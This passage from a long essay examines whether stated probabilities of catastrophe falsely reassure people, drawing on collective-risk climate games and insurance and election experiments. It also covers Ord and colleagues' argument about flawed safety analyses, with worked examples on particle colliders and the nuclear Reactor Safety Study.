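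They concluded that one way to help groups in high-risk situations is to convince people that they will very probably lose a lot of money if they invest too little. This is good advice when the loss really is that likely. A player who faced a 10 per cent risk but believed it was 90 per cent would pay €20 to avoid an expected loss of €4.

A real catastrophe would involve far larger losses than the game, in which nobody could lose more than €40, only twice a fair share of the cost of prevention. If a disaster would cause losses a thousand times the cost of preventing it, the break-even probability is 0.1 per cent, so a 10 per cent chance is a hundred times what is needed to justify action. People who sensibly ignore a 10 per cent chance of losing €40 might still take a 10 per cent chance of losing their country very seriously.

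Each level of risk also had only ten groups. If the level made no difference, a gap as wide as five successes versus one would still occur about one time in seven. The gap between five and none is harder to attribute to chance.

A longer version of the game is a better test for false reassurance because both its risk levels are above the break-even probability. Players received 100 points a day for 28 days, joined a new group of six each day and needed 300 points per group to be safe. After a failure, the chance of losing that day's remaining points was 90 per cent in one half of the experiment and 60 per cent in the other. A player who contributed a fair share in a successful group kept 50 points, while one who contributed nothing in a failing group could expect to keep 10 points at the higher risk and 40 at the lower. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social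 norms* reports that the higher risk led to stronger norms of contributing, and that these norms promoted cooperation. It was reasonable to contribute somewhat less at the lower risk, where failure left players an expected 10 points worse off rather than 40, though some may also have found 60 per cent too reassuring.

*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* repeated the experiment in 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, and found contributions similar to those before. Living through the pandemic did not make people noticeably more careful about a simulated disaster.

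We can't tell from payments alone whether a player who gives little has misread the odds or has understood them and decided to gamble. One way to find out is to ask players for the odds several times during the game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes the original game with AI language models as the players. In rounds 1, 5 and 10, the researchers ask each model what the chance of disaster is. The models' answers don't show how people think, but researchers could ask people the same question.

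### When success leaves some danger

In the original game, reaching the target made everyone completely safe, which few real precautions do. If a safe future makes people relax, as Dupuy believes, then leaving some danger even after they reach the target might keep them working. It could also make them do less, since people may not want to pay for protection that could fail.

In *Does risk communication really decrease cooperation in climate change mitigation?*, Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo (2018) tested this with 180 people in Germany. Ten groups faced a 70 per cent chance of losing everything if they missed the target and no risk if they reached it. Another ten faced the same 70 per cent chance if they missed it, but also a 20 per cent chance if they reached it. The last ten faced a 90 per cent chance if they missed it and a 20 per cent chance if they reached it.

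A player with an amount E who could secure the target by paying C should do so if

$$(E - C)(1 - \pi) > E(1 - p), \quad\text{or}\quad C < \frac{p - \pi}{1 - \pi}\,E,$$

where p is the risk after failure and π the risk that remains after success. With E = 40 and p = 70 per cent, it is worth paying up to 28 units of the game's currency if success brings complete safety, but only 25 if a 20 per cent risk remains. The remaining risk should therefore have made people a little less willing to pay.

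Groups did not reach the target less often when some risk remained. Six of the ten groups reached it when success meant safety. With a remaining risk of 20 per cent, eight groups reached it in one condition and nine in the other, but these differences were not statistically significant. The clear effect was in the final round, when players who would still face some risk after reaching the target paid more. Some of the groups that expected complete safety had been on course until then, but cut their payments sharply and missed the target. Farjam and colleagues suggest that the remaining risk kept the other players alert.

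*Investing into climate change mitigation despite the risk of failure* (2019) reports an online follow-up by the same researchers with 894 adults in the United States. The risk after failure was always 90 per cent, and the risk remaining after success ranged from zero to 40 per cent. With no remaining risk, 93 per cent of groups reached the target, compared with 97 per cent when the remaining risk was 10 per cent and between 89 and 92 per cent at the higher levels. In a statistical model, contributions peaked at a remaining risk of slightly over 20 per cent.

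The researchers conclude that remaining risk increases contributions. I put less weight on the peak than they do, because nearly every group succeeded and the model's estimate of the curve's downward bend is compatible with no bend. But I see no sign in either experiment that people stop contributing when they learn that success may not save them. A government that admits its climate policy could fail therefore has some reason to expect the admission to do no harm, at least among people who believe the policy still improves their chances.

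### Would certainty have worked better?

Dupuy's argument implies that something important changes between 100 per cent and every figure below it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a modest version of this in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts, and worked out how much weight the students gave to each probability. For losses, the weight of a probability p was roughly

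$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\left(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}}.$$

This formula gives a 90 per cent chance of loss a weight of about 0.77 and a certain loss a weight of 1. Moving from 90 per cent to certainty therefore adds about 0.23 to the weight, more than twice the rise in probability, as Dupuy might expect. But a one-in-six chance has a weight of about 0.23 and a 1 per cent chance about 0.04, so the students gave small chances of loss more weight than their probabilities, rather than treating everything less than certain as safe.

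The shared-target game allows a rough comparison between likely and certain losses. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a version with 240 people in Western Australia. Groups that missed the target were certain to lose 90 per cent of their remaining money, the same expected loss as a 90 per cent chance of losing all of it. When the players knew that the target was $120, nine of ten groups reached it. In the 2008 game, where the loss was likely but not certain, only five of ten did.

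The difference between five groups in ten and nine in ten may have little to do with whether the loss was certain. The Australian players could also tell each other what they thought the group should pay and pledge their own contributions. In the American experiment, 93 per cent of groups succeeded without pledges when failure carried a 90 per cent chance of losing everything, rather than a certain loss.

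Milinski and Innocenti, in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, provide better evidence that even the certainty of a loss can fail to make people act. They had 540 students in Nottingham play the game with a 90 per cent chance of losing everything at the end. In one version, groups also had to be on track after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. At these checks, every player in a group that was behind lost £1, £4, £8 and £16 respectively. These losses did not depend on chance, and avoiding them cost nothing extra because the payments also counted towards the final target. Yet 18 of the 30 groups missed at least one check, and about the same share reached the final target as in the version without checks.

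The reason seems to be that some players had decided from the beginning to let others pay. In the groups without checks, 65 of 180 players gave less than their fair share in total, and a player's first-round contribution was a good predictor of her total. The others usually made up the shortfall, but groups with more low payers were more likely to fail. Telling the low payers that a loss was certain did not help much, since they were relying on someone else to prevent it. A country that expects its neighbours to cut emissions could likewise do too little itself, even if it fully believed a prediction of catastrophe.

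### Not knowing how much is enough

People can be uncertain about how bad a disaster would be or about how much effort will prevent it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared the effects of these two uncertainties in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups kept cooperating when they did not know exactly how much they would lose by crossing a dangerous threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

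Hurlstone and colleagues describe a second experiment by the same pair, published in 2014, that shows how this happens. Groups of ten bought chips to avert a disaster that would cost every player €15. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip anyone bought also earned each player €0.05. When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, 80 per cent of groups avoided the disaster, but no group did when the number needed could be anything from 100 to 200.

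Suppose the group has already bought its 100 cheap chips and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. One more chip costs €1 and reduces the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth about 15 cents to each player. Each player also earns 5 cents from the chip, for a total gain of about 20 cents. The ten players together gain about €2, more than the chip costs, but the player who buys it loses about 80 cents. Every player faces the same incentive, so the buying stops.

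Narrowing the range raises the value of each chip. Between 140 and 160, a chip is worth about 80 cents to its buyer, which is still less than it costs. Between 145 and 155, it is worth about €1.55, so buying it pays once the group has reached the edge of the range. In the experiment, no group avoided disaster with the wider range, while 40 per cent did with the narrower one. The players behaved much like people who understood the odds perfectly and were looking after their own money.

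Hurlstone and colleagues found the same pattern in their game of ten rounds. Some groups knew only that the threshold could lie anywhere from $0 to $240, and paid $101.40 on average, compared with $119 in groups that knew it was $120. If $120 had been the true figure for everyone, 30 per cent of the uncertain groups would have been safe, against 90 per cent of the others. This looks like a serious failure, until one asks what the uncertain groups should have paid. For a total payment of Q dollars, the group could expect to be left with

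$$(240 - Q)\left(0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{Q}{240}\right),$$

which is highest when Q is about $107. The uncertain groups paid within $6 of the best amount for the group as a whole. On the researchers' calculation, groups of purely selfish players would have stopped at about $11.

Other groups started with the same wide range and received an early warning before round 6. Payments barely changed when the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, the groups paid $124.20 on average. Only two of those ten groups reached the $132 that guaranteed their safety, although it would have cost each player only $22 in total. The others accepted a real chance of disaster to save a few dollars, and their average payment was almost exactly what the selfish calculation predicts.

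These results matter for climate policy because a carbon budget stated with odds is an uncertain threshold. A finance minister has only a weak reason to cancel a power station if she knows that it will raise the risk slightly and that most of the harm will fall on other countries. She would have a stronger reason if everyone knew that this power station would tip the world into disaster. Governments have partly recreated that certainty by agreeing on a limit of 2°C, although Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists have not found a dangerous threshold there. An invented threshold may help people cooperate, but it also makes warming of 1.9°C look safe.

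### How people read small chances

The games with a shared target test both how people understand a risk and whether they trust each other. Insurance experiments remove the question of trust because each person decides for herself.

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey asked people to bid for insurance against losses of known probability. When the probability was low, the bids split into two clusters, with many people bidding nothing and others bidding several times the expected loss. One might expect most bids to be a little above the expected loss, which is 40 cents for a 1 per cent chance of losing $40.

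This is good evidence that some people treat a small chance as zero. But others found the same figure alarming, and an average of all the bids would have hidden both reactions. The stakes were also small, and people who don't insure against an expected loss of 40 cents might well insure their houses.

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people can tell small chances apart. They described a chemical plant and gave different people different figures for the chance of a deadly accident, from one in 100,000 to one in ten million. People rated the plant about equally risky whatever the figure, though the largest was a hundred times the smallest. They distinguished the chances better when the researchers compared them in detail with more familiar risks, such as car accidents. People given only a figure may therefore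 not be reassured by one in ten million when they should be, or alarmed by one in 100,000.

Most well-known estimates of catastrophe are far larger than this. It isn't obvious that people would round Ord's one in six for the next hundred years to zero. But the same estimate can look small when it is given per year. If the risk is the same every year, one in six over a century is about 0.18 per cent a year, or one in 550.

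The conversion also works in the other direction. If an event has a chance p of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

A flood with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent, chance of happening at least once in 30 years. The two figures describe the same risk, but people react to them differently. Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006) that people saw more danger in a flood risk stated over a longer period, such as 30 years, than in one stated for a single year. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020), Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther studied choices about protection that affected what people earned. Over six experiments, stating the risk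 over a longer period made people more willing to protect themselves. The effect lasted when they made the decision repeatedly and saw the result each time.

A probability can falsely reassure people because of the period it covers, and whoever states it can easily correct this by using a longer period. But the longer period is not always the right one. A chance of one in 10,000 a year becomes about 50 per cent over 7,000 years, which is not a sensible basis for choosing a house. Someone buying a house for 30 years needs the 30-year figure, but someone renting it for a summer does not. The formula also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. If a dam has a spreading crack, or a technology is becoming more powerful, the yearly chance rises, and a calculation based on this year's figure gives an answer that is too low.

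### Votes, genes and trees

The strongest evidence that a probability can keep people from acting comes from elections. *Projecting Confidence* (2020), by Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, compared two ways of reporting the same race. Polls traditionally report the share of the vote each candidate can expect, but forecasters now often publish each candidate's chance of winning, which is usually much more lopsided. If a candidate is expected to get 52 per cent of the vote, with a standard error of two points, and the error follows a bell curve, she has an 84 per cent chance of winning.

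People who saw a candidate's chance of winning became more certain of the result than people who saw vote shares, and many confused the two figures. In a game where people could pay to vote for their side, forecasts of the chance of winning reduced turnout. In survey data from the 2016 US presidential election, people who expected a decisive result were less likely to report having voted, but this alone doesn't show that forecasts kept them at home.

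A candidate with an 84 per cent chance of winning has about a one-in-six chance of losing, roughly the chance Ord gives of an existential catastrophe, yet her supporters relaxed. This is worrying, but the comparison has limits. The experiment compared probabilities with vote shares, which are also numbers, rather than with a forecast that had no numbers. Election forecasts also usually lead with the favourite's chance of success, whereas estimates of catastrophe lead with the chance of disaster. "An 83 per cent chance of survival" might well reassure people more than "a one-in-six chance of catastrophe". A single vote also matters less when one side is far ahead, so some of those who stayed at home may have judged their influence correctly.

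Medical studies have tested whether people act on risk estimates when they themselves would benefit. In *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (2016), Gareth Hollands and colleagues combined 18 studies of people who learned their genetic risk of conditions such as lung cancer or heart disease. Smokers who received an estimate were no more likely to quit than those who didn't (odds ratio 0.92, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 1.35). The researchers found no effect on exercise either, and at most a very small one on diet.

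The review found no clear evidence that patients who learn they lack a dangerous gene conclude that they can carry on smoking, as doctors might fear. People who learned they had a risky gene did not change their behaviour more than people who learned they lacked it. Many of the studies were poor, so modest effects in either direction remain possible. Smoking is also hard to quit, and a person may fully believe a risk and still fail to act on it. Still, the review gives reason to doubt that a published figure must have a large effect, whether good or bad.

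A vivid account of the disaster might do more than numbers to prompt action. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change on 59,440 people in 63 countries. None varied the stated chance of catastrophe, so the experiment cannot show whether people do less when told the chance is 10 per cent than when told catastrophe is certain. One presented the effects of climate change in a deliberately frightening way, and it raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 per cent, more than any of the others.

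The researchers also let people do a tedious task on a screen, and paid to plant trees according to how much they completed. None of the 11 approaches, including the frightening one, led people to earn more trees than the control group, and several led them to earn fewer.

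## How can a very small calculated probability be wrong?

In the shared-target games, the experimenters set the odds, so players had no reason to doubt a stated chance of 10 or 90 per cent. But engineers have to calculate the odds that a nuclear reactor will melt down, and they can make mistakes. When their answer is very small, the chance that they made a mistake may be much larger than the chance they calculated.

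In 2008 Ord and colleagues expressed this worry as a formula and applied it to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Nuclear power is a second test, because reactors have now run long enough that we can compare their record with an early prediction.

### Adding the chance of a mistake

Let X stand for the disaster and A for "the safety argument is sound". A disaster can happen while the argument is sound or while it is flawed, and these two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up. Each of them equals a conditional probability multiplied by the probability of its condition. With the sign ¬ for "not", this gives

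$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of a disaster X if the report's argument A is sound. This estimate can allow for errors in some of the argument's steps, but it can't fully allow for the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

Here is an illustrative example, with numbers that Ord and colleagues made up. A report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Her own probability should then be

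$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6},$$

or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had said one in a trillion, or had called the catastrophe impossible, her answer would still be about one in a million. Past a certain point, extra zeros in a calculated probability give no extra safety.

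The correction hardly matters when the calculated probability is much higher. If the report had said 10 per cent, the same doubts would bring the total to 9.99 per cent. It also hardly matters when little is at stake, since few people would worry about an additional one-in-a-million chance of a house fire. But it matters for catastrophes, because an additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives.

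Doubt about the argument behind a probability of one in a billion can raise the figure much more than it can lower it, because the figure is already close to zero. If the probability is near the middle of the scale, doubt can lower it as easily as raise it.

### How often do arguments fail?

The example assumes that one argument in a thousand is flawed, and Ord and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that this assumption is not too pessimistic. The first is the rate at which journals retract papers. In MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about six in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions followed honest errors rather than misconduct, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

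A very small calculated probability can also be wrong because of an arithmetic mistake. Hospital staff have every reason to calculate doses correctly, yet studies of drug charts imply that about 1 to 2 per cent of doses are wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts are more careful, and suggest a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. Even a lower rate adds up over a long argument. If each of 30 steps has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent.

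A very small calculated probability can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, because the model or the theory behind it may be inadequate. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The physics they needed was available, but their model was too narrow. Lord Kelvin's error came from the theory of his time. He calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

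These examples show that good scientists make serious mistakes, but the error rates are open to challenge. Biomedical papers may be a poor guide to physics, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. Physicists also examine a claim about the end of the world more closely than an average paper. On the other hand, the rates leave out any errors that nobody has noticed.

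No such evidence supports the other one-in-a-thousand figure, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and the result depends on it just as much. If it were one in ten, the total would be about one in 10,000. If it were one in a million, the total would be two in a billion, only twice the figure in the report. Flawed arguments often have true conclusions. An engineer who finds a mistake in the calculations for a bridge doesn't conclude that the bridge will probably fall, because she knows that most bridges stand. To estimate this figure, a reader has to ask how likely she would think disaster was if she had never seen the argument. That is much harder to answer for a machine unlike any before it than for a bridge.

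Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. No one knows of any way it could, and refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two fears cancel. They don't cancel when physicists have described how the disaster could happen.

Their own argument may be flawed, as they admit. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the 10 per cent chance that they are right raises the probability to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

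### The colliders and the strange matter

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started in 2000, some people worried that it might produce a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary atoms lack. In the worst case, a strangelet would absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth.

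A strangelet made in a collider could cause a catastrophe only if several unlikely things were all true. Stable strange matter would have to exist, some of it would need a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make it. The strangelet would then have to survive long enough to slow down and start fusing with ordinary nuclei. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes two physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who went through a similar chain and called some of the links "unlikely" and "exceedingly unlikely". They also remarked that repeating the word "unlikely" would not calm fears of total disaster.

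Physicists therefore looked for evidence that did not rest on theory alone. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of these collisions are at least as violent as those in the collider. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist. Two groups used such arguments to calculate an upper bound on the risk. One group, led by Arnon Dar, used the rate at which stars explode to conclude that the chance of a catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years was below one in 50 million.

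The Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that this was nowhere near small enough to settle the matter. About six billion people were alive, so a chance of one in 50 million of killing them all is an expected loss of

$$\frac{6 \times 10^9}{5 \times 10^7} = 120 \text{ deaths}.$$

A one-in-50-million risk of death is trivial for each person, comparable to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. Multiplied by the world's population at the time, it gives an expected 120 deaths. No government would have let physicists switch on RHIC if they had known it would kill exactly 120 members of the public. Kent argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, because people usually want to avoid gambles with very large losses. Alvaro de Rújula, who led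 a panel on the question at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Anyone who rejects that calculation still needs another way to decide when a risk to everybody is too large.

One in 50 million is an upper bound on the risk, so it doesn't mean that physicists expected RHIC to kill 120 people. The argument did not exclude a risk that high, but the true risk could have been zero, as Kent stresses. He finds the theoretical case against strangelets generally convincing, but he criticizes physicists for offering the bound as sufficient reassurance on its own. Someone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether she would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows.

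Brookhaven's reviewers, led by Wit Busza, made a worse mistake. In the first version of their report, they said that a bound of about one in 10,000 on the risk left "a comfortable margin of error". By Kent's method, that bound allows up to 600,000 expected deaths. Kent suspects that the reviewers confused ruling out a probable catastrophe with ruling out an improbable one. On their most cautious assumptions, if catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. But if the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

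After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew the comforting remarks and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They maintained that the theoretical arguments were enough. But as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the collider partly because of the first version of the report. Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003. This is close to a pure case of false reassurance, since officials could have fully understood the report and still trusted it too much.

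To set a limit on the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, which did not accept a yearly risk above about one in a million of an accident that might kill around five people. Scaled up to the world's population, this gave a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ a year, or far less if the lives of future generations count. He concedes that some people would find such a limit impossibly strict, and that the benefits of physics might justify accepting more risk. He also discusses the "asteroid test", which would allow any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe us out, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent isn't persuaded, and his doubt seems justified, because the existence of a larger natural risk doesn't excuse adding an artificial one.

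### Did the mistakes matter?

Ord and colleagues also describe a flaw in the literature on RHIC that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets perish. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

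This episode shows that a widely used safety argument can contain a gap that experts miss for years. But the corrected bound was lower than the original one, so it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Kent's own paper also contained an error, which stood for 12 years. In 2015 he added a note saying that he had overstated one of the reviewers' bounds by a factor of two, though this did not affect his case. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he wrote that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the argument has to exclude the end of the world. He wanted laboratories to appoint a second team to play devil's advocate.

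CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008, raised a similar fear about microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano analysed the danger and concluded that there was no significant risk, but they published no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. A number that small can only be the probability of a catastrophe if the physics is right, because the chance of being mistaken about the physics is higher than one in 10⁴⁰.

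The published analysis is more convincing than the number because it contains three arguments, all of which would have to be wrong for the danger to be real. Several theories imply that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar objects that got stuck in the Earth and did no harm. If it neither evaporated nor stayed charged, it would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

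Suppose, for illustration, that each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws were independent, the chance that all three arguments fail would be one in a billion. They are probably not fully independent, since the same physicists made all three arguments using some of the same physics. If the failure of the first raised the chance of failure to one in ten for each of the others, the chance that all three fail would be one in 100,000. That is still a hundred times lower than the chance that a single argument fails. Adding a second independent argument therefore usually strengthens the case more than adding a few decimal places to the first.

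Ord and colleagues were not satisfied with the LHC's safety argument. They supposed, again for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and that the argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below about 0.15 per cent, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. They asked for more analysis, including by people who aren't physicists. The LHC's years of running without harm since then don't show that they were wrong to ask, because a one-in-a-million risk would almost certainly not have led to disaster.

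A small probability may also have no real calculation behind it. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent could find nothing in the wartime analysis that would yield such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high.

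### How engineers calculate a meltdown

Collider physicists had to argue about a disaster with no precedent. Reactor engineers have more data to work with, because pumps and valves break often even though meltdowns are rare. They use a method called probabilistic risk assessment to combine the failure rates of parts into a probability of an accident.

The US government had few such data when it first studied severe reactor accidents in 1957. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the resulting report estimated that such an accident could kill up to 3,400 people. Experts guessed that the chance of one was about one in a million per reactor per year, but officials admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of that chance.

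Fifteen years later, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began directing a team that tried to do better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resulting *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, took three years and cost about four million dollars.

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Some paths end with a cool reactor and others with a molten core. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one safety system to every combination of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers can then estimate how often a whole system will fail, even if it never has.

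A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fault trees and event trees fit together. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and either of two emergency cooling pumps is enough to prevent a meltdown. Each pump has a one-in-100 chance of failing to start. If the pumps fail independently, the fault tree gives a one-in-10,000 chance that both fail. The event tree multiplies this by the chance of a burst pipe and gives one meltdown in 10 million years.

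Now suppose that both pumps share a power supply, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of being dead. The chance that neither pump starts rises to about 11 in 10,000, and the meltdown becomes 11 times as likely. Engineers call the failure of both pumps from one shared fault a common-cause failure. An analyst who forgets the shared supply will report too low a probability even if the arithmetic is correct.

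Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by 1980. But the team thought most core melts would kill nobody, because the containment building and the ground would trap most of the radioactivity. They estimated that the 100 reactors together had a one in a million chance per year of causing an accident that killed 1,000 or more people, and noted that a meteorite was about as likely to do so.

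The operating record was still too short to test the calculation. American commercial reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core meltdown. If the true chance had been one in 1,000 a year, 20 times the estimate, there would still have been about an 82 per cent chance of no meltdown in that time.

The team admitted they couldn't prove they had included every possible accident, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the result much. In their summary's charts, they allowed for an error of a factor of five in either direction in the nuclear probabilities.

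### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study as soon as it appeared, and Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about its summary. In 1977 the commission appointed a review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included both critics and defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but criticised how Rasmussen's team had used it.

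Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Some of the study team's choices had probably raised it, such as giving operators little credit for improvising during an accident, as operators had done after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Other choices had probably lowered it, such as an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team claimed. They were certain only that the margin of error was too narrow, and could not say by how much.

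Some of the problems came from the method itself. A simple tree treats each part as either working or broken, but valves can leak and fires vary in size. Nobody can draw a tree that includes everything, so there is always doubt about what such a calculation leaves out. In the formula's terms, the margin of error that Rasmussen's team published covered uncertainty within their argument, but not the chance that the argument had missed something.

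Lewis and colleagues criticized the executive summary most, the part that politicians and the public read. They found that it included too little about the uncertainties and did not convey the full consequences of an accident. According to a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, they complained about its "soothing tones". One table in the summary listed a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as one in five billion, compared with one in two million for lightning, with no margin of error for either.

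Hendrie (1979), chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent Congress a new policy statement on 18 January. The commission withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It told a correspondent soon afterwards that it had not abandoned the study altogether, and it wanted staff to use probabilistic risk assessment more. Staff could compare accident sequences or designs where the data allowed it, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision. If they cited its overall results, they had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting any probability far lower than experience could confirm.

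A few days later, the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report told viewers that "some of the reassurance [the government] had been peddling about nuclear safety was unfounded". Lewis explained on the programme that his group had shown that people knew much less about the risk than the study claimed, not that the risk was higher.

### Three Mile Island and after

On 28 March 1979, less than ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

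Three Mile Island partly vindicated WASH-1400, which had identified small leaks of coolant, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important sources of risk. The accident combined all three. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. The study had also found that one valve arrangement contributed most to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor, and engineers had dealt with it by 1978. Someone who ignored the overall figure and read the list of likely accidents would have been well prepared. The accident also released little radioactivity and caused no immediate deaths, as the study had predicted for most core melts.

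The overall figure looks less impressive. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the country's largest commercial reactors by 1978. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 1.5 per cent. At five times that rate, the top of the study's stated range, it was about 7 per cent. One accident is weak evidence for the higher rate.

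Many experts had expected the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities to prove too high, not too low. The regulatory staff behind the Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974) thought the draft's probabilities were generally too pessimistic, though they had not examined all of them. The US electricity industry's research institute concluded in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's core-melt figure was probably 12 times too high, and could not be too low by more than a factor of four. A paper in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400* (1981), reports that the institute thought the margin of error was perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by as much as Lewis's group claimed. The paper also used the operating record to argue that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. At the time, engineers did not know how badly the core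 at Three Mile Island had melted. They found out only when they looked inside the reactor later in the decade.

Since 1975, water-cooled reactors broadly like those Rasmussen's team studied have run for very roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.75 core melts in that time. There have been two such accidents, at Three Mile Island and at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. (This count excludes Chernobyl, where the reactor that exploded in 1986 had a very different design.) If the estimated rate were right, the chance of two or more accidents would be about 17 per cent, so the record is consistent with it. If the true rate were 12 times lower, as the industry's researchers thought, that chance would be about one in 500.

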